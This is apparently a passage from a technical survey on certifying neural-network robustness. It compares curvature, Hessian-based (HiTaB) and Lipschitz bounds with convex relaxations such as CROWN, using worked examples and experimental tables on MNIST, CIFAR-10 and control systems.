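The rule applies to networks with several outputs, convolutions and skip connections. It also covers the ELU, whose second derivative does not exist at zero, because the proof compares slopes at two points instead of differentiating twice. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, all the Lipschitz constants in the rule are 1, so the network's curvature constant is at most the sum of the layers' curvature constants.

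### Constants anchored at the input

Because a certificate only compares x with other points, Entesari and colleagues define an anchored Lipschitz constant, which fixes one of the two points in the definition at x:

L(x) = max over y ≠ x of ‖f(y) − f(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖.

For tanh at x = 2, the anchored constant is just under 0.582. The global constant is 1, but tanh has a slope of 1 only at zero, and any straight line from the point at x = 2 to another point on the curve is less steep. An anchored constant holds at every distance from x, so the certified radius is not limited by the size of a ball around x, as it is with the local constants of Hein and Andriushchenko.

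The gradient's Lipschitz constant K can also be an anchored constant, because the quadratic bound on the margin only compares gradients with the one at x. In the composition rule, K_g, K_f and one of the two L_g factors become anchored constants, and the other L_g becomes the norm of the inner function's Jacobian at x. Only L_f stays global, because the proof uses the outer function's slope at the perturbed point, which is unknown.

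Entesari and colleagues compute the anchored constants of tanh in advance for a grid of inputs and then look them up. A strict proof would have to show that the stored values are not too small between grid points. On fully connected MNIST networks of several depths, the anchored bounds on both slope and curvature were much lower than the global ones.

### Proving that an adversarial example exists

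The curvature constant also limits how far the margin can rise above its linear approximation. Moving a distance ε in the direction that lowers the margin fastest gives a margin of at most

m − gε + ½Kε².

If g² ≥ 2Km, this expression reaches zero at

ε = (g − √(g² − 2Km)) / K.

The decision boundary is therefore at most this far away. Entesari and colleagues call the result an attack certificate, and the perturbation is computed from the gradient. For m = 0.5, g = 2 and K = 3, the attack certificate gives an upper bound of 0.33 and the closed-form certified radius is 0.22, so the true radius lies between these values.

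The condition holds only where the margin is small or steep. In the earlier example with m = 2, g = 0.5 and K = 3, g² is 0.25 and 2Km is 12, so there is no attack certificate.

Entesari and colleagues computed these certificates for a CIFAR-10 network with six fully connected layers and a clean accuracy of 56.19%. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), its certified accuracy was 47.16%. They also found attack certificates for 808 of the 10,000 test images, 645 of them within that radius. The network's accuracy under the best possible attack at that radius is therefore between 47.16% and 49.74% (56.19% − 6.45%).

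PGD gave a tighter upper limit on this network, 48.46%, so attack certificates add little when PGD works well. Their advantage is that they need no search, but on a 1-Lipschitz network, Entesari and colleagues could produce them for only about 150 of 5,000 correctly classified images.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Entesari and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature by adding λK to the loss, and adjusted λ as training went on to keep the training accuracy near 60%. They used the global K because computing the certified radius of every training image would take too long. The next table compares these networks with two Lipschitz-based methods. CRM uses LipLT to enlarge the certified radii during training, and SLL builds networks from 1-Lipschitz residual layers. All radii are in the ℓ2 norm.

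| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6C2F | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| 6C2F | curvature | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| 6F | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| 6F | curvature | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| Lip-3C1F | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| Lip-3C1F | SLL + curvature | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

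The curvature method improved both clean and certified accuracy on 6C2F (six convolutional and two fully connected layers) and 6F (six fully connected layers). Adding it to SLL raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 1.6 percentage points but lowered clean accuracy by four. At 108/255, certified accuracy rose by 5.1 points.

The comparison with CRM changes both the training and the certificate, so the table does not show how much each contributes. A separate test applied both certificates to the same 6F network, and the curvature certificate gave the larger radius for every test image, but that network had been trained to suit curvature certificates. All the networks in the table have clean accuracies of 53% to 62%, compared with 95% for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

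### Local constants for gradient and curvature

A verifier that splits the inputs into small boxes only needs constants that hold within each box, and these can be much smaller than global ones. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, developed such constants for reachability analysis, the study of how large a network's output can become over a set of inputs. If the output is a rival class's score minus the correct class's score, a maximum below zero certifies robustness.

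Their method, local LipLT, first bounds each neuron's pre-activation over the region, which limits the activation's slope to a range from α to β. It then splits the activation into a linear part dz and a remainder, as LipLT does. LipLT sets d to the midpoint of the slope range, which is the best choice when every neuron has the same range. When the ranges differ, the midpoint can give a looser bound than multiplying the layer norms. In a two-neuron example with slope ranges of 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.7, the midpoint gives a Lipschitz bound of 6.56, while the product of the norms gives 6.22. Sharifi and Fazlyab instead use d = β/2, which they prove is never worse than the product. In the example it gives 6.09, and the best possible d gives 5.96.

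They put these constants into Singla and Feizi's formula for the Hessian, together with local limits on each activation's second derivative. The result is a curvature constant K for the region. For a box of half-width ε around x with n inputs, the output f is at most

f(x) + ‖∇f(x)‖₁ε + ½Knε².

The factor n appears because K limits curvature in the ℓ2 norm, and the corners of the box are √n ε away from its centre. Sharifi and Fazlyab also prove that moving the expansion point a limited distance from the centre towards the corner where this bound is largest never makes the bound worse.

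The test network steers a simulated quadrotor past two obstacles. It has six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons and three outputs. The verifier split the inputs until its upper and lower bounds were within 0.01 of each other. With the gradient and curvature, it needed 0.93 million branches and 386 seconds, compared with 4.89 million branches and 679 seconds for an earlier verifier that used only Lipschitz constants.

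The quality of the constants mattered about as much as the use of the gradient. When Sharifi and Fazlyab computed the constants by multiplying the layers' norms, their method took 711 seconds, longer than the Lipschitz-only verifier took with LipSDP's tighter constants. With LipSDP, their method took 181 seconds, including 7 seconds to compute the constants. Running time also rose steeply with depth, from 0.05 seconds on small random tanh networks with one hidden layer to 1.9 seconds with two and 47.5 seconds with three.

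### HiTaB: adding the Hessian at the centre

A curvature constant assumes the worst curvature in every direction, even if the function is nearly flat at the point of expansion. HiTaB, which Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) introduced in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, uses the actual Hessian at that point and limits only how fast the Hessian changes. Let T be the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. Then

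f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀδ + ½δᵀ∇²f(x)δ + (T/6)‖δ‖³.

The factor of 1/6 comes from integrating the change in the Hessian twice along the line from x to x + δ, first to bound the change in slope and then to bound the change in value.

The largest value of this expression over a ball generally has no closed form, so Entesari and Fazlyab maximise each term separately. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at x, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. For an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the bounds on the rise in f are:

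| Order | Largest possible rise in f | Tighter than the order above it when |
|---|---|---|
| zeroth | Lε | |
| first | gε + ½Kε² | ε ≤ 2(L − g)/K |
| second | gε + ½λε² + (T/6)ε³ | ε ≤ 3(K − λ)/T |

Suppose L = 4, g = 1, K = 6, λ = 2 and T = 24. The first-order bound is tighter than the zeroth-order one at radii below 1, and the second-order bound is tighter than the first-order one at radii below 0.5. At a radius of 2, the zeroth-, first- and second-order bounds are 8, 14 and 38, so the Lipschitz constant alone gives the tightest bound. At 0.8 they are 3.2, 2.72 and 3.49, and at 0.2 they are 0.8, 0.32 and 0.27. HiTaB computes all three and keeps the smallest, which takes almost no extra time once it has the second-order bound.

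The remainder shrinks with the cube of the radius, but maximising the terms separately can still make the closed-form bound too high by an amount proportional to ε². This happens when the gradient points along one axis and the function curves upwards along another, because no single perturbation can then maximise both terms. Entesari and Fazlyab tried tighter numerical methods and found the gains modest for the extra computation.

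### Bounding the change in the Hessian

The constant T also comes from a composition rule. For a chain with one neuron per layer, the rule reduces to

T_f L_g³ + 3K_f L_g K_g + L_f T_g.

With the constants from the earlier example and T_f = T_g = 1, this gives 27 + 4.5 + 2 = 33.5, compared with 6.5 for the curvature constant. The inner Lipschitz constant is now cubed, so a loose value loosens the bound even more. With many neurons per layer, the rule also sums absolute values over the neurons of the previous layer, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel. Entesari and Fazlyab recover some of the lost tightness by treating the last two layers as one function.

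Limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant avoids most of this growth. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) independently derived bounds for networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers. Their bound on the Hessian grows linearly with depth, and their bound on the third derivatives grows quadratically. For orthogonal layers, tanh activations and an overall Lipschitz constant of 1, going from four hidden layers to eight raises the Hessian bound from about 3.1 to 6.2 and the third-derivative bound from about 19 to 66.

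### From balls to boxes

HiTaB's constants are also for the ℓ2 norm, so Entesari and Fazlyab convert its bounds to boxes in the same way. For a box of half-width ε with n inputs, the second-order bound on the rise in f becomes

‖∇f(x)‖₁ε + ½nλε² + (T/6)n^(3/2)ε³.

They also give a version for boxes with different widths in different directions.

The conversion multiplies the cubic term by about 15 for six inputs and by about 170,000 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs. The second-order bound is tighter than the first-order one only below a certain half-width, which the conversion also shrinks by a factor of √n. The bounds are therefore much better suited to systems with few inputs than to ℓ∞ certificates for images.

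### Branch-and-bound with higher derivatives

HiTaB computes L, K and T once for the whole network. For each box it then needs only the value, gradient and Hessian at the centre. The loose constants matter less as the boxes shrink. Entesari and Fazlyab tested HiTaB on the quadrotor problem, with a controller of the same size as before, and compared it with Sharifi and Fazlyab's first-order method. The table gives means over ten runs.

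| Tolerance | Bound | Branches | Time | Time per 1,000 branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | first-order, local | 908,000 | 320.4 s | 0.35 s |
| 0.01 | HiTaB | 119,700 | 108.7 s | 0.91 s |
| 0.001 | first-order, local | 1,613,000 | 555.0 s | 0.34 s |
| 0.001 | HiTaB | 434,800 | 531.4 s | 1.22 s |

At a tolerance of 0.01, HiTaB needed less than a seventh of the branches and a third of the time. At 0.001 it needed about a quarter of the branches, but computing the Hessians used up nearly all the time saved. The remaining difference of 24 seconds is smaller than the variation between runs. The smaller advantage in branches at the finer tolerance is surprising, because smaller boxes should favour the second-order bound. Maximising the terms separately leaves an ε² error, which may be part of the reason. The implementation runs only on a CPU, and the experiments cover only boxes.

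Wei and colleagues explain why even first-order bounds can save so many branches. To reach a tolerance of τ, a zeroth-order verifier may have to shrink its boxes to a width proportional to τ, while a first-order verifier may need only a width proportional to √τ. With n inputs, the worst-case number of boxes grows like 1/τⁿ for the zeroth-order bound and 1/τ^(n/2) for the first-order one. For a unit cube with four inputs, L = K = 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, their formulas give worst cases of about 1.6 × 10¹³ and 1.6 × 10⁷ boxes. Each box takes longer to bound at higher orders, by a factor of up to n for the gradient and n² for the Hessian.

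They used the bounds to verify neural Lyapunov functions, taking the tightest available bound for each box and processing many boxes at once on a GPU. The hardest step is to prove that the Lyapunov function decreases as the system moves. With two-layer Lyapunov networks, this step took 0.7 seconds for a pendulum (two state variables), 13 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart (four), and eight minutes for a quadrotor (six). It took nine and a half hours for a robot arm (eight).

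## Convex and curvature bounds on the same networks

Convex and curvature certificates both bound the smallest margin over a norm ball, or the distance at which the margin reaches zero. Computing either quantity exactly is a nonconvex problem, so both methods replace it with a dual problem whose value never exceeds the true value. They differ in how they make the dual problem solvable.

### Splitting the network or limiting the multiplier

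The convex methods use a separate multiplier for every equation linking one layer to the next, which splits the problem into one small minimisation per neuron. The bound is loose because the neurons can then take combinations of values that no single input could produce.

Singla and Feizi treat the network as a single function and use one multiplier η, which they keep small enough for the whole problem to be convex. The bound is loose when the best multiplier lies outside this range.

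A convex relaxation uses bounds on each neuron's pre-activation over the ball, so it is tighter where the activation functions are nearly linear within those bounds. A curvature bound uses the exact margin and gradient at the input, but its curvature constant usually has to hold for every possible input, not just those in the ball.

### A softplus example

The function

f(x) = softplus(x₁ + x₂) + softplus(x₁ − x₂)

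is a smooth version of the two-neuron ReLU network from the earlier sections. At the origin, f is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386 and its gradient is (1, 0), which has length 1. The slope of softplus never exceeds 1 and its second derivative never exceeds ¼, which gives f a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a curvature constant of ½ in the ℓ2 norm.

Over a disc of radius r around the origin, each pre-activation ranges from −√2 r to √2 r. Softplus is convex, so the upper line of the linear relaxation is the chord across that range, which has slope ½ for both neurons. Adding the two chords cancels the x₂ terms. The table lists the resulting upper bounds on f.

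| Bound | Formula | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true maximum | 2 ln(1 + e^r) | 2.627 | 4.254 | 8.036 | 12.005 |
| curvature | 2 ln 2 + r + r²/4 | 2.636 | 4.386 | 9.386 | 16.386 |
| linear relaxation | r − √2 r + 2 ln(1 + e^(√2 r)) | 2.849 | 4.943 | 9.664 | 14.486 |
| intervals | 2 ln(1 + e^(√2 r)) | 3.264 | 5.772 | 11.321 | 16.971 |
| Lipschitz | 2 ln 2 + 2r | 3.386 | 5.386 | 9.386 | 13.386 |

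For small r, the curvature bound is too high by only about r⁴/96, while the linear relaxation is too high by about r²/4. The curvature bound is this tight because both neurons reach softplus's maximum curvature at the origin, so the worst-case constant matches the actual curvature there.

At larger radii the r²/4 term dominates, and the linear relaxation becomes tighter than the curvature bound near r = 4.4. But the Lipschitz bound becomes tighter than the linear relaxation near r = 3.3 and tighter than the curvature bound at r = 4, so the linear relaxation is never the tightest of the four here.

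If the margin is 4 − f, the true radius is 1.855. The closed-form curvature bound certifies a radius of 1.802, the linear relaxation certifies 1.572, and interval bounds and the Lipschitz constant both certify about 1.31. Singla and Feizi's search gives the true radius exactly. The Hessian of this margin has eigenvalues between −½ and 0, so η can be as large as 2, but the best η is only 1.07.

If the margin is f itself, the certificate needs a lower bound on f, and the ranking changes. At r = 1 the true minimum is 0.627. A linear relaxation can use any tangent to softplus as its lower line. The tangent at 0 gives a bound of 0.386, and tuning moves the tangent point to −1, where the bound is exact. Intervals give 0.435 and the curvature formula only 0.136. Beyond r = 1.09 the curvature formula can no longer prove that f is positive, while intervals prove it at every radius. Using the convexity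 of f would raise the curvature bound at r = 1 to 0.386, still below the interval bound.

### Away from the sharpest bend

The origin is the best place for a global curvature constant. At the point (2, 0), both neurons are on a flatter part of softplus, and the upper bounds over a disc of radius 1 come out in a different order:

| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| true maximum | 6.097 |
| second-order Taylor | 6.166 |
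| linear relaxation | 6.185 |
| curvature, local constant | 6.245 |
| Lipschitz | 6.254 |
| curvature, global constant | 6.265 |
| intervals | 6.893 |

The linear relaxation is now tighter than the curvature bound. The local constant, computed as Sharifi and Fazlyab propose, covers only the pre-activation ranges that occur within the disc. This lowers the curvature constant from 0.5 to 0.46, but the linear relaxation remains tighter at this radius. At a radius of 0.5, the local constant is even smaller, and the curvature bound of 5.177 is slightly tighter than the linear relaxation's 5.181.

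At radius 1, the second-order bound from HiTaB, which uses the actual Hessian at the input, is the tightest in the table. At radius 2, the linear relaxation is tighter, with a bound of 8.362 compared with 8.560 for the second-order bound. At the origin, using the Hessian doesn't tighten the bound, because the Hessian's largest eigenvalue equals the curvature constant.

Sharifi and Fazlyab emphasise that their bound matches the function's value and gradient at the centre, which CROWN's lines generally do not. They illustrate this with a single neuron whose pre-activation is x₁ − 2x₂, where both inputs lie between −ε and ε. With tanh and ε = 1, CROWN's upper line is 0.32 too high at the centre, and its slope in the pre-activation is 0.44 when the true slope there is 1. But a better match at the centre does not guarantee a tighter bound over the region. The true maximum output is 0.995, and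 CROWN's line gives a bound of 1.64, while the curvature formula with global constants gives 6.85. CROWN's bound is tighter here because its line depends on the whole pre-activation range and so accounts for tanh flattening out on both sides.

### From softplus to ReLU

Softplus approaches the ReLU when its bend becomes sharper. The function ln(1 + e^(βz))/β has a maximum second derivative of β/4, and the curvature constant of the two-neuron network becomes β/2. The gradient at the origin and the Lipschitz constant stay the same. At r = 1, the upper bounds are:

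| β | True maximum | Curvature | Linear relaxation | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.627 | 2.636 | 2.849 | 3.386 |
| 2 | 2.127 | 2.193 | 2.472 | 2.693 |
| 4 | 2.009 | 2.347 | 2.416 | 2.347 |
| 10 | 2.000 | 3.639 | 2.414 | 2.139 |
| 100 | 2.000 | 26.014 | 2.414 | 2.014 |

As β increases, the curvature bound grows without limit, roughly as β/4. The linear relaxation converges to 1 + √2, the bound the dual network gave for the ReLU version on the same disc. The Lipschitz bound converges to the true maximum of 2, because moving right from the origin turns both ReLUs on at once and keeps the slope as steep as possible all the way.

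Making the activation's bend β times sharper has the same effect on the ranking of the two bounds as making the disc β times larger. The linear relaxation therefore becomes tighter than the curvature bound at a radius of about 4.4/β. For any fixed radius, a sharp enough activation makes the curvature bound useless.

### Parabolas for two-layer ReLU networks

A ReLU has no finite curvature constant, but parabolas that bound it do. Singla and Feizi use such parabolas to extend their approach to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They start with a ball of radius ρ, compute each neuron's pre-activation bounds over it, and enclose each unstable ReLU between a lower and an upper parabola. Summing these parabolas, weighted by the output weights, gives a quadratic lower bound on the margin.

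The certificate is the distance from the input to the nearest point where that quadratic is zero. Zhang and colleagues had used the same parabolas with CROWN but kept the resulting quadratic convex. Singla and Feizi drop this restriction, because minimising a distance subject to a single quadratic constraint is one of the few nonconvex problems that can be solved exactly and efficiently. The parabolas are valid only within a distance ρ of the input, so the certified radius is the smaller of ρ and the computed distance. Increasing ρ loosens the parabolas and shortens the computed distance, so bisection can find the ρ that equals it.

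On the two-neuron ReLU network with r = 1, each pre-activation lies between −√2 and √2. The upper parabola for each neuron is (z + √2)²/(4√2), where z is the pre-activation. Adding the two gives

(x₁² + x₂² + 2√2 x₁ + 2) / (2√2),

whose largest value on the disc is 2.061. The linear relaxation gives 2.414 and the true maximum is 2, so the parabolas remove about 85% of the error.

The improvement was smaller on a trained network. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs, the mean certified ℓ2 radius against the runner-up class rose from 0.501 with CROWN to 0.592 with the quadratic bound. The quadratic bound took two to four seconds per image, compared with about 0.2 seconds for CROWN. Singla and Feizi give no version for deeper ReLU networks.

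### CROWN and curvature radii on trained networks

Singla and Feizi also compared their curvature certificate with CROWN on sigmoid networks with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer. The table gives mean certified ℓ2 radii against the runner-up class. The regularised networks were trained with a penalty of weight 0.01 on the curvature bound.

| Dataset | Layers | CROWN, standard | Curvature, standard | CROWN, regularised | Curvature, regularised |
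|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 0.284 | 0.485 | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| MNIST | 3 | 0.246 | 0.069 | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| MNIST | 4 | 0.195 | 0.005 | 0.406 | 1.053 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.372 | 0.382 | 0.405 | 0.550 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.191 | 0.014 | 0.248 | 0.379 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.297 | 0.400 |

With standard training, the curvature certificate is better than CROWN's on two-layer networks but far worse on networks with three or four layers. Training with the penalty makes the curvature certificate better on the deeper networks too. On the four-layer MNIST network, the penalty doubles CROWN's radius and multiplies the curvature radius by more than 200.

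The collapse with depth comes mostly from a loose curvature constant. Singla and Feizi compared the proven constant with the largest Hessian eigenvalue measured at the test images, averaged over pairs of classes. They used MNIST networks that had also been through their adversarial training.

| Layers | Measured, no penalty | Proven, no penalty | Measured, with penalty | Proven, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
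| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 19 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

Without the penalty, going from two layers to four raised the measured curvature about 12-fold and the proven constant almost 5,000-fold. The measured values are lower limits on the true constant, so the proven constant may be somewhat less loose than it looks in the table.

Training on PGD examples lowers measured curvature but does not solve this problem. A four-layer MNIST network trained this way kept 96.26% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. On this network, the curvature method certified a mean radius of only 0.007, while CROWN certified 0.254. The curvature method certified none of the test images at radius 0.5.

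Each row of the radius table compares the two methods on the same networks, so the difference in radius cannot come from the weights. The choice of rival class also affects both methods equally. When Singla and Feizi tried a random class and the lowest-scoring class instead of the runner-up, both methods' mean radii increased.

However, the test uses the original CROWN, which chooses its lines by a fixed rule and handles the ℓ2 norm poorly because it bounds each neuron separately. The later methods α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN reduce these weaknesses. Entesari and colleagues compared their closed-form curvature radius only with Lipschitz-based certificates and Singla and Feizi's method, so their results do not show how it compares with the newer linear bounds.

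A comparison in the ℓ∞ norm would favour the convex methods. For the regularised two-layer network, K is 5.5, so the curvature term ½Kε² lowers the bound on the margin by about 0.7 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so covering an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 requires an ℓ2 radius of 2.8, at which the term lowers the bound by about 21.6. The strongest ℓ∞ results for images accordingly come from training with interval bounds and branch-and-bound.

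### Training for curvature or for convex bounds

In a second set of experiments, Singla and Feizi compared whole training methods. They trained softplus networks with the curvature penalty and their own adversarial examples, certified them with the curvature method, and compared them with networks trained with the convex outer polytope or CROWN-IBP. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

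| Training | Activation | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curvature | softplus | 98.68% / 69.79% | 97.43% / 57.78% | 95.60% / 53.19% |
| convex outer polytope | ReLU | 89.33% / 44.29% | 89.12% / 44.21% | 90.17% / 44.66% |
| CROWN-IBP | ReLU | 89.49% / 44.96% | 87.77% / 44.74% | 84.40% / 43.83% |
| CROWN-IBP | softplus | 88.48% / 42.36% | 86.58% / 42.14% | 82.74% / 41.34% |

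Curvature training gave higher clean and certified accuracy at every depth, although its lead in certified accuracy shrank from about 25 percentage points with two layers to about nine with four. On Fashion-MNIST with two layers, its certified accuracy was 54.39%, compared with 48.61% for CROWN-IBP and 46.3% for the convex outer polytope.

The networks use different activations, but softplus alone does not explain the advantage, because CROWN-IBP did slightly worse with softplus than with ReLU. The comparison also changes the training loss, the adversarial examples and the certificate at once, so it cannot show which of them produced the gain.

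Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. Singla and Feizi used weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.07 for the three depths. With a weight of 0.01 at every depth, certified accuracy would have been 14.21% with three layers and 6.25% with four, well below both convex methods. They also tuned CROWN-IBP, by varying one of its settings and keeping the best result.

The curvature figures may also be too high because they cover only the runner-up class, while the convex outer polytope bounds the margin over every other class.

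At a radius of 0.5, the two-layer results are much closer. Curvature training certified 95.5% of the test images, CROWN-IBP with ReLUs 91.38% and the convex outer polytope 90.2%, all with clean accuracies near 98.7%. The larger gap at 1.58 therefore reflects the accuracy the convex methods lose when training on large ℓ2 balls. All these experiments use fully connected networks, so they provide little evidence about convolutional networks, where researchers mostly use convex training.

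### Taylor bounds and CROWN in branch-and-bound

A looser bound can be the better choice inside branch-and-bound if it is fast enough. Sharifi and Fazlyab tested this by putting several bounds into the same input-splitting procedure. They used it to compute, to within 0.01, the reachable states of a double integrator, a simple controlled system, after one time step. The controller was a tanh network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons.

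| Bound | Mean branches | Time |
|---|---|---|
| intervals | 8.5 | 15.6 s |
| CROWN | 1 | 3.3 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 1 | 3.2 s |
| Lipschitz | 4 | 0.12 s |
| gradient and curvature | 3.5 | 0.04 s |

CROWN's bound was tight enough that it needed no splitting. The gradient and curvature bound needed 3.5 branches on average but was about 80 times faster overall. Much of that speed advantage may come from software overhead. Three seconds is very long for CROWN on such a small network, and intervals were even slower, although they take far less computation per branch. The branch counts are better evidence about the bounds themselves, and they favour CROWN. But a task that needs at most a few splits does not show how the methods compare on small boxes, where Taylor bounds improve fastest.

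The paper that introduced HiTaB has no comparable test. Entesari and Fazlyab compared HiTaB only with the first-order Taylor method on the quadrotor problem. They discuss CROWN and GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method for smooth activations in α,β-CROWN, as related work but did not run either. Their comparison therefore shows that adding the Hessian to a Taylor bound greatly reduced the number of branches, but not whether HiTaB is better than splitting activation ranges with GenBaB.

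### Linear relaxation of the gradient

A convex relaxation can also bound the gradient. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022), by Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, applies linear bound propagation to the computation of a ReLU network's Jacobian. At a kink, where the ordinary gradient does not exist, the method uses the Clarke Jacobian, which covers the slopes on all sides.

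At an unstable neuron, the calculation multiplies the arriving slope J by a factor between 0 and 1, so the product lies between

−ReLU(−J) and ReLU(J).

These limits have the same shape as the activations that linear bound propagation already handles. If J lies between −1 and 1, for example, the chords give

(J − 1)/2 ≤ product ≤ (J + 1)/2.

Fast-Lip and RecurJac instead use a separate interval for the product, here −1 to 1.

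The advantage appears when several neurons depend on the same slope. Suppose two unstable neurons both receive J, and the input reaches them with weights 1 and −1. The gradient is the first product minus the second. Intervals put it between −2 and 2. With the linear bounds, J cancels, and the gradient lies between

(J − 1)/2 − (J + 1)/2 = −1 and (J + 1)/2 − (J − 1)/2 = 1,

which is its exact range. This is the same kind of cancellation that makes linear bounds on the output tighter than intervals, and here it gives a smaller local Lipschitz constant. Shi and colleagues describe their relaxation as much tighter than the earlier interval bounds, and the auto_LiRPA library includes an implementation.
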